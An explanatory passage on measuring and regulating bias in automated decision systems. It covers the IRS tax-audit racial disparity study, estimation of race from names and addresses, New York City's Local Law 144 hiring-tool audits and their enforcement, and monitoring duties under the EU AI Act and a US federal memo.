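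Elzayn and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let Y be 1 for a person who is investigated, B be 1 for a member of the group, and b be the estimated probability of membership. If the probabilities are correct, then in a large sample

weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)]/Var(B)

straight-line gap = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)]/Var(b).

The first covariance is positive if members of the group face more investigations than other people with the same b. The second is positive if, within each group, people with a higher b face more investigations. When both are positive, as in the third row, the true gap lies between the two estimates. An auditor can check the signs if a sample of people have stated their race.

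### What EU law permits

European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but does not class age, sex or nationality as sensitive. Article 4a of the EU AI Act, *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, lets providers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, as IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* explains. For this second group, the possible bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a does not require them to look for bias.

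Everyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose. The organisation has to limit reuse of the data, control and document who sees them, keep them from other parties, and record why it needed them. It must also delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to keep the permission narrow.

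The ban on access by other parties is hard to reconcile with using a trusted third party, and the article doesn't specify whether a contractor working for the operator counts as another party. An outside auditor could probably still send code for the operator to run, as journalists did in Amsterdam, because the operator would share only totals. Early deletion may make an audit harder to repeat.

### When only selected people have known outcomes

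Even with perfect group data, an office that investigates only flagged applications doesn't know how many errors it missed. In the benefits office example that introduced the fairness measures, the system flags 400 of group A's 1,000 applications, 280 of them rightly, and 280 of group B's 1,000, 140 of them rightly. If the office assumes that every unflagged application is sound, it gets these results:

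| | Group A, true | Group A, apparent | Group B, true | Group B, apparent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base rate | 40% | 28% | 20% | 14% |
| Share of errors caught | 70% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 16.7% | 17.5% | 16.3% |

The system appears never to miss an error, and the gap in false positive rates shrinks from 2.5 percentage points to 0.4. Using only the investigated applications would be worse, because every sound application among them was wrongly flagged, so the false positive rate would be 100% in both groups.

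An office can correct this by investigating a random sample of unflagged applications, including during a pilot. If it checks 100 from each group, it should find about 20 errors in group A and 8 in group B. That implies about 120 missed errors among group A's 600 unflagged applications and 58 among group B's 720, and the estimated false positive rates return to 20% and 17.5%. The estimates are still rough. For group A, the share of errors caught could be anywhere from about 62% to 79%.

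The checks put 172 people with sound applications through an investigation, in addition to the 260 whom the system wrongly flags. Choosing people at random at least spreads the burden of these checks without regard to group, and the protections for people in a pilot, such as continued payments, would help ease it.

A lender has a harder problem, because it can't find out whether applicants it would normally refuse would repay unless it lends to some of them. The lender bears the losses, and borrowers who default may end up worse off than if it had refused them. Records from other lenders help a little, but refused applicants who found a loan elsewhere may not be typical of everyone who was refused.

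### The US tax audit study

Elzayn and colleagues faced both problems. They studied about 148 million US tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had selected 780,627 for ordinary tax audits, which examine a taxpayer's return rather than the software that selected it. They estimated race from first name, surname and census block group, an area that usually has 600 to 3,000 people. They included first names because these identify Black Americans better than surnames do. The average estimated probability of being Black was 12.2%, which matches the census figure.

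The weighted method gave an audit rate of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else. The straight-line method gave a wider gap:

| Taxpayers | Average audit rate | Gap, weighted | Gap, straight line |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 0.53% | 0.81 points | 1.34 points |
| Claimed the earned income tax credit | 1.45% | 1.96 points | 2.90 points |
| Did not claim it | 0.31% | 0.10 points | 0.18 points |

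The earned income tax credit is a refundable credit for workers on low and moderate incomes. Black taxpayers claim it more often, and the IRS audits claimants more often, but in the main breakdown this explains about a fifth of the overall racial gap in audit rates. Between 70% and 73% of the gap comes from different audit rates for Black and other claimants, though other ways of dividing the gap put that share between 32% and 83%. Deliberate unequal treatment is an unlikely cause, because race was not an input and the IRS selected most of these returns automatically.

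### How far can the estimated race be trusted?

To check whether the true gap lies between the two estimates, US Treasury economists matched tax returns with public voter records from North Carolina, where many voters state their race. They worked behind a firewall and gave the other researchers only anonymised results. They found a unique match for 47%, which left about 2.5 million records. Both covariances were positive for all taxpayers and for credit claimants. For people who did not claim the credit, the check did not confirm that the straight-line figure is an upper limit, and the true gap in North Carolina was slightly larger than that figure.

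Registered voters in one state may not be typical, so the researchers reweighted them to resemble the country and repeated the check in six other states, with similar results. The main findings also changed little when they recalibrated the probabilities, left out the 27% of taxpayers with a missing name or address, or estimated race from address alone, which avoids assuming that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated. The gaps were comparable across tax years from 2010 to 2018.

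Three other economists, Derby, Dowd and Mortenson, later compared the estimates with recorded race in *Statistical Bias In Racial and Ethnic Disparity Estimates Using Bayesian Estimation* (2025). They found that the method overstates the probability that non-White people are White, so it understates differences between White and non-White taxpayers in the earned income tax credit. If the same is true of tax audits, the estimates are more likely to understate the gap than to overstate it. Derby and colleagues had also warned, in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for BIFSG Disparity Estimates* (2024), that ordinary margins of error are too narrow because they ignore uncertainty about each person's race. Elzayn and colleagues accounted for this uncertainty, and their results were only slightly less precise.

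The measured gap also depends on the comparison group. The IRS audits Hispanic taxpayers more often than other groups except Black taxpayers, according to the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024). Because "non-Black" includes Hispanic taxpayers, comparing Black taxpayers with White taxpayers alone would probably show a larger gap.

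### Testing other rules for choosing returns

The gap might reflect who underpays. Ordinary tax audits can't show whether it does, since the IRS chose those returns because they looked suspicious. But the IRS also runs a research programme that examines randomly sampled returns almost line by line. Elzayn and colleagues pooled 71,878 of these returns from 2010 to 2014 and weighted them to represent all taxpayers.

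They first compared credit claimants who had underreported similar amounts. For each race and each band of underreporting,

audit rate in the band = overall audit rate × (share of audited returns in the band ÷ share of all returns in the band).

The random audits provide the last share, which is the share of all a group's returns that fall in a given band. Suppose the IRS audits 3% of a group's returns. If a band contains 20% of the group's audited returns but 10% of all its returns, the audit rate in that band is twice the group's overall rate, or 6%. In every band, the audit rate was higher for Black claimants.

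The researchers then treated the randomly audited claimants as a population whose errors they knew. They ranked the returns by four rules and selected the top 1.45% under each, matching the IRS's actual audit rate. Two rules used the errors the audits had found, which no tax agency could know in advance. The other two used predictions from a machine learning model.

| Rule for choosing returns | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreporting found |
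|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Largest overclaimed credits, known | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Largest overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Largest total underreporting, known | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Largest total underreporting, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

Looking for overclaimed credits produces a racial gap in audits close to the real one, while looking for all underreported tax reverses it. Overclaimed credits often involve a child whom the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, and the random audits found such mistakes on 26.6% of Black claimants' returns and 16.3% of others'. This difference is partly due to the rules, since an unmarried person usually can't claim a partner's child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans. The largest underpayments come mostly from hidden business income, and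 the claimants who hide the most are disproportionately not Black. The choice of what to look for caused much of the disparity, as it did with the health score that predicted costs instead of illness.

It doesn't explain the whole gap. With perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits, the gap would be 1.08 points, compared with the actual 1.96. Prediction errors probably add to the gap. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a child belongs to the taxpayer, and these records more often lack the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

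The IRS keeps its selection formula secret, so the simulations only approximate it. They may also depend on few returns. If about 19% of the random sample claimed the credit, the same share as among all taxpayers, the top 1.45% of claimants would be around 200 returns. The actual number may differ because the IRS samples some kinds of return more heavily.

Switching the target to total underreporting would also make audits more expensive. The IRS spends about $370 to audit a claimant's return with substantial business income, and about $23 to audit any other claimant's return. The switch would raise the share of audits that involve substantial business income from 3% to 93%, and the average cost of an audit roughly tenfold. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the extra underreporting detected would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS might have to audit fewer claimants until it had trained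 more examiners.

### What the IRS did

In May 2023, IRS Commissioner Werfel told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency was "deeply concerned". In September, the IRS (2023) said its own work had confirmed the general findings. It promised fewer audits of refundable credits, changed how its risk score used information about where children live, and announced pilots of two new selection methods.

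The responsible IRS division started 86,521 earned income credit audits in the 2024 fiscal year, 53% fewer than the 183,607 it started in 2023, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) by TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for taxes. Fewer audits mean a smaller burden, but cutting every group's audits by the same percentage doesn't change the ratio between groups. If the rates of 3.00% and 1.04% both fell by 53%, Black claimants would still be 2.9 times as likely to face an audit.

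One pilot uses machine learning to check eligibility for credits, and the other looks for false business expenses. In May 2025 neither had produced results, and TIGTA criticised the IRS for having no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its selections every year. To do this, it estimates race much as Elzayn and colleagues did, though the Treasury's advisory committee wants the IRS to collect data on race directly.

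The IRS also blamed dishonest tax preparers, who it said serve many Black taxpayers. The committee could not verify this, and the IRS's figures suggest a small effect. Black taxpayers were an estimated 20% of credit claimants and 26% of those who used high-risk preparers, so they were about 1.4 times as likely as other claimants to use one. Even if the IRS had audited only these preparers' customers, all at the same rate, it would have audited Black claimants at about 1.4 times the rate of other claimants.

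When a taxpayer doesn't reply to an audit letter, the IRS closes the audit as if it had found an error, and its officials say Black taxpayers are less likely to reply, according to *Tax Enforcement*, a report from the US Government Accountability Office. The IRS uses past results to plan new audits, so it could mistake a missing reply for cheating and select similar people again. Random selection wouldn't remove this mistake unless examiners also followed up on unanswered letters.

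The IRS now has fewer people for the more expensive audits. It lost thousands of auditors and other staff in fiscal 2025, and its audits collected $3.5 billion less, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. The rate of improper payments on refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, according to Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*. Concern about such payments previously led Congress and government watchdogs to press the IRS to audit more credit claimants, and the new figures could lead them to do so again.

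## Do laws requiring audits and monitoring bring unfair systems to light?

The IRS confirmed the racial gap in its tax audits only after outside researchers had estimated it. A law can instead make operators measure such gaps themselves and publish the results. New York City did this for hiring software with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, the law was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial software. Employers and software companies have since published more than a hundred audits. Many report sizeable gaps between groups, but employers that publish no audit have faced little risk of investigation.

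### What Local Law 144 requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and explains the main duties in a set of frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or choose people for promotion must have had an independent auditor examine it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

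The audit consists mostly of calculating impact ratios. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to calculate them for each sex, each of seven racial or ethnic groups, and each combination of sex and race or ethnicity. It does not require them for age or disability. Auditors may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must still report the group's size and selection rate.

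If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can hide a gap among the highest scores. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and these are 140 men and 60 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.43.

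Local Law 144 sets no passing score and doesn't require an employer to change or drop a tool because of a low ratio, though laws against discrimination still apply. One sample audit in the city's rule includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and an employer with that result would still have met the audit requirement. Meta's settlement over housing advertisements, by contrast, set numerical targets.

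### Which tools the law covers

Whether a tool needs an audit depends on how much weight the employer gives its output. The law applies if the employer relies on the tool's score, ranking or recommendation alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two employers buy the same software. One weights the score at 40% and experience and education at 30% each, so that employer needs an audit. The other weights all three equally, so it doesn't. An applicant could get the same score from both employers and would have no way to learn the weights.

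In ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*, a lawyer said that several of his clients had put their audits aside after the final rule clarified the definition, because they judged that people had enough say in their decisions.

A tool that searches a database for people to invite to apply is also outside the law, because those people haven't applied for a particular job. The gaps at Barcelona's job agency appeared when staff matched people on a register with vacancies and shortlisted them. A similar search in New York might not need an audit.

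### Why a missing audit may not be a breach

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report. Most of the employers in the sample were companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses.

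The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It might also have completed an audit and kept it private, or posted it where the students didn't look. Only some of these are breaches, and an outsider can't tell which one applies. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city.

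Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the 13 different reports the students found were below 0.8, the four-fifths rule's limit. This could be because employers chose not to publish unfavorable audits. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These are only their impressions, but one employer had removed a report with low ratios from its website before the students began.

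Employers can also save money by not publishing their audit figures. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a single violation that lasts a year, and a published ratio could help rejected applicants bring a more expensive lawsuit. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against disparate-impact rules has probably reduced the threat from federal agencies, but this also weakens the law, which relied partly on federal regulators to act on the figures employers published.

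### What 116 audits reported

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, including audits for about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women.

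This figure differs so much from nine ratios in 386 partly because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. An audit that covers every required group has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations. If 2.3% of ratios are low and scattered at random, about 42% of such audits will contain at least one low ratio. The remaining difference may come from the larger and later sample.

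It also doesn't necessarily follow that 53% of the tools are unfair, because some of the groups are tiny. In one of the rule's sample audits, the employer selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. The law doesn't require confidence intervals, so a reader may not be able to tell a serious gap from chance variation in a small group.

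A high ratio can be just as misleading, because the law lets several employers pool their data. Suppose one employer's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.60. Other employers using the same tool select 950 of 1,900 men and 950 of 1,900 women. The pooled ratio is 0.98, and every employer that contributed data can publish it. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained. For instance, JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seem to include results from the same calculations.

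Some audits included no real applicants. An auditor may use test data if an employer has too little data of its own, and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor generated applicants' scores at random, so the scores would differ between groups only by chance, even if the tool would score real applicants unequally. In another audit, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

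DCWP has set no requirements for test data, but it forbids auditors to estimate applicants' race or sex from information such as names and addresses, which the IRS uses to estimate race. If a client never asked applicants about race, its auditor can therefore invent applicants but can't estimate the race of real ones. A better rule would allow estimates if the auditor reported their likely error, and would reject test data that were never run through the tool.

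The audits also departed from the rule in ways that make them hard to compare. In 54% of them, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools, but outsiders cannot check. One vendor advertised that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group.

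### How missing data can change a ratio

Applicants can usually decline to state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some of the people the tool had assessed, and in several it was missing for well over half of them. The law requires auditors to report how many people have missing information but leaves those people out of the ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing applicants could move each ratio. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and a further x applicants of unknown group. The group's selection rate is lowest if all x belong to it and the tool rejected them all, and highest if all x belong to it and the tool selected them all:

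s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x).

Dividing both ends by the selection rate of the most selected group gives bounds on the impact ratio.

In the sample audit in the city's rule, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%) and 412 of 797 White applicants (51.7%, the highest rate), so the reported ratio is 0.84. Another 250 people did not give their sex or race, and the calculations below assume that race is missing for all of them. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them, the Black selection rate would be 170/640, or 26.6%, and the ratio would be 0.51. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

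A milder assumption is that the missing applicants have the same racial mix as the known ones. Black applicants are 15% of those who stated their race, so about 38 of the 250 would be Black. The bounds are then 0.77 and 0.94. These are the results for three of the groups:

| Group | Reported ratio | Bounds if all 250 belong to the group | Bounds if the 250 have the known racial mix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
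| Black | 0.84 | 0.51 to 1.27 | 0.77 to 0.94 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.97 | 0.60 to 1.33 | 0.88 to 1.05 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 0.85 | 0.12 to 1.78 | 0.77 to 0.95 |

In the real audits that reported the number of missing applicants, 70% of the ratios had a lower bound below 0.8 under the first assumption and 28% under the second. The second percentage is smaller because each group receives only its share of the missing people, so fewer possible rejections can lower its rate. This is why the lower bound of the Hispanic ratio in the table rises from 0.60 to 0.88.

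Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools violate the four-fifths rule. The first assumption can't be true of every group at once, since the same 250 people can't all be Black and all be Hispanic. The second is unlikely, according to Gerchick and colleagues, because people who withhold their race may differ from those who state it. The second assumption also keeps the comparison group's rate fixed. If the tool had selected all 77 of the missing White applicants and rejected all 38 of the missing Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.71, below the calculated bound of 0.77.

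Auditors could narrow the bounds without learning anyone's race by using the tool's records to count how many of the missing applicants it selected. If it selected 125 of the 250, at most 125 of the missing applicants could have been both Black and rejected, and the first lower bound would rise from 0.51 to 0.64. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require auditors to publish the number of missing applicants selected.

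### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforced the city's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The 17 potential problems involve matters such as audit quality, the auditor's independence and how a company posted its results, so they are not findings of discrimination.

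Both reviews probably missed the more important cases. The 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. An employer that used a tool but published no audit would not have been on those lists.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find such employers. But an applicant who receives no notice usually doesn't know that software was involved, and people who tried to complain had trouble reaching the department. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer.

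DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread breaches and had limited resources. Few test complaints got through, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers obey the law. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to handle complaints better, check whether employers repeat their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of tools. It refused to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all the potential problems the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced 20% of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, so their firm benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

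Enforcement may have become stricter in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes DCWP as more aggressive, with more money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. That description covers all of the department's work, including consumer protection, and doesn't establish that hiring software has become a priority. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated tools affect employees. The city also had to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June to examine its agencies' own software and take complaints from the public. By September it had budgeted for six positions but announced nothing more about the office's work, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). None of these measures stops an employer from deciding that a tool isn't covered.

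### The case for the law

Local Law 144 has nevertheless produced evidence that outsiders could not have collected by sending out paired résumés, because only employers and vendors know what happened to thousands of real applicants. The audits also report on combinations of race and sex, unlike the totals from Amsterdam's welfare pilot. Most criticism of the law comes from people who read the documents it made public.

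There are reasonable arguments for leaving out a pass mark. Results for small groups would often miss it by chance, and an employer close to the limit could choose the time period or the pool of companies that gave the best result. The law also gives employers a reason to think about whether they need a tool. Columbia News Service reports in *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) that some had stopped using such tools by September 2024, even though the city had taken no enforcement action. Whether applicants benefited depends on what replaced the tools, because no law requires an audit of a recruiter who reads résumés unaided.

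These benefits don't outweigh the law's main weakness, which is that employers with the worst results have the strongest reason to withhold them and can do so most easily. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or only made it harder to monitor. Gerchick and colleagues propose a public register where employers must file an audit before they use a tool. The register would keep earlier audits online and show each tool's version number and its results at the cut-offs employers actually use. It would work better if employers also had to list the tools they consider exempt and explain why. Leaving a tool out would then be a breach, and an inspector could check the reasons for each exemption.

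### Testing and monitoring under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates a system for as long as it is in use, while New York requires an audit once a year. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software for recruitment and software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. The heaviest duties apply to the provider, usually the company that developed the system, which would be hard for a city government to regulate. A provider that considers a listed system not to be high-risk must document its reasons and show them to the authorities on request, so null compliance is less of a problem for regulators, though not for the public.

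Article 60 allows providers to test many high-risk systems on real people before release, but doesn't oblige them to. The provider submits a plan to the national authority, and in most countries the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. A test can last six months, and the provider can extend it by another six. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, with an exception for some police work. Staff must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

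Under these conditions, a city running a pilot like Amsterdam's would have needed each applicant's consent. People could have avoided an experimental investigation, but refusals could have made the gaps between groups even harder to measure. A silent trial, followed by a live test with volunteers, would fit the rules better.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime after release, following a written plan. The data may come from the organisations that use the system. In principle, this could reveal a gap that opens three months after an annual audit, or one that affects only one customer. However, the article doesn't specify a fairness measure, set a limit or require providers to publish their findings. If a provider monitored only overall accuracy, a regulator would have to notice the omission in the plan.

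This has not yet been tested in practice. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Duties of US federal agencies

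In the United States, the main federal requirements apply to the government's own systems. The White House Office of Management and Budget set them out in an April 2025 memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memo treats a system as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Before using such a system, agencies must test it under conditions that reflect the real task and assess its likely effects. They must also keep monitoring it for harm, including violations of civil rights law, train staff and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and are supposed to stop using systems that don't meet the requirements.

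The memo exempts small, temporary pilots from these practices if they meet certain conditions, including certification and tracking by a senior official. This makes experiments easier but removes some protection when an agency knows least about a system. Senior officials can also grant waivers for other systems. The memo replaced one from 2024 that explicitly directed agencies to look for unequal effects on different groups. Agencies can still compare effects across groups to check that they comply with civil rights law, but the current memo doesn't prescribe a measure.

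| | Local Law 144 | EU AI Act | US federal memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Employers and employment agencies | Mainly providers | Federal agencies |
| Timing | Once a year | Throughout the system's life | Before use and continuing |
| Fairness measure | Impact ratio | None prescribed | None prescribed |
| Numerical limit | None | None | None |
| Publication of group results | Required | Not required | Not required |
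| Start | July 2023 | December 2027 or August 2028 | April 2025, with a year to comply |

New York's law is the only one of the three that gives outsiders numbers to check. The other two require more thorough work, but the public has to trust a regulator or the agency to look at the results.

### Do accepted methods exist?

A law that requires operators to monitor their systems without specifying how relies on professional standards to supply the method. Rao and colleagues held three workshops with more than 250 participants in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers to find out what practitioners lacked. They conclude that validated methods and best practices are still at an early stage. One participant complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Others asked who should do the monitoring, how often, and how it differs from an audit.

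For legal compliance in particular, deciding what to monitor was harder than deciding how. Participants doubted that companies could be trusted to check their own compliance, and pointed out that staff tend to measure whatever is easy to measure. Local Law 144 has this problem because impact ratios are easy to calculate but don't show whether the tool rejected good candidates.

Rao and colleagues concentrated on generative AI, such as chatbots, and collected opinions without testing any methods. Their conclusion is too pessimistic for systems that approve, reject or flag people. Statisticians already know how to put a confidence interval around a ratio, keep the false alarm rate low during continuous checks and estimate missed cases from a random sample. Lawmakers could require all of this now. They would still have to choose the measure of fairness and how large a gap calls for action, which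 no technical standard can settle.

Methods for auditing chatbots really are scarce. A chatbot has no selection rate, and the most developed way of forecasting its faults relies on another model to detect them. A law that prescribed today's tests in detail would soon be out of date. Lawmakers could instead require developers to keep the records that any later method will need, such as the model version, its instructions and a protected sample of conversations. Vendors of hiring software could keep similar records of scores and cut-offs, so that an auditor with a better method could examine decisions that an earlier audit had missed.
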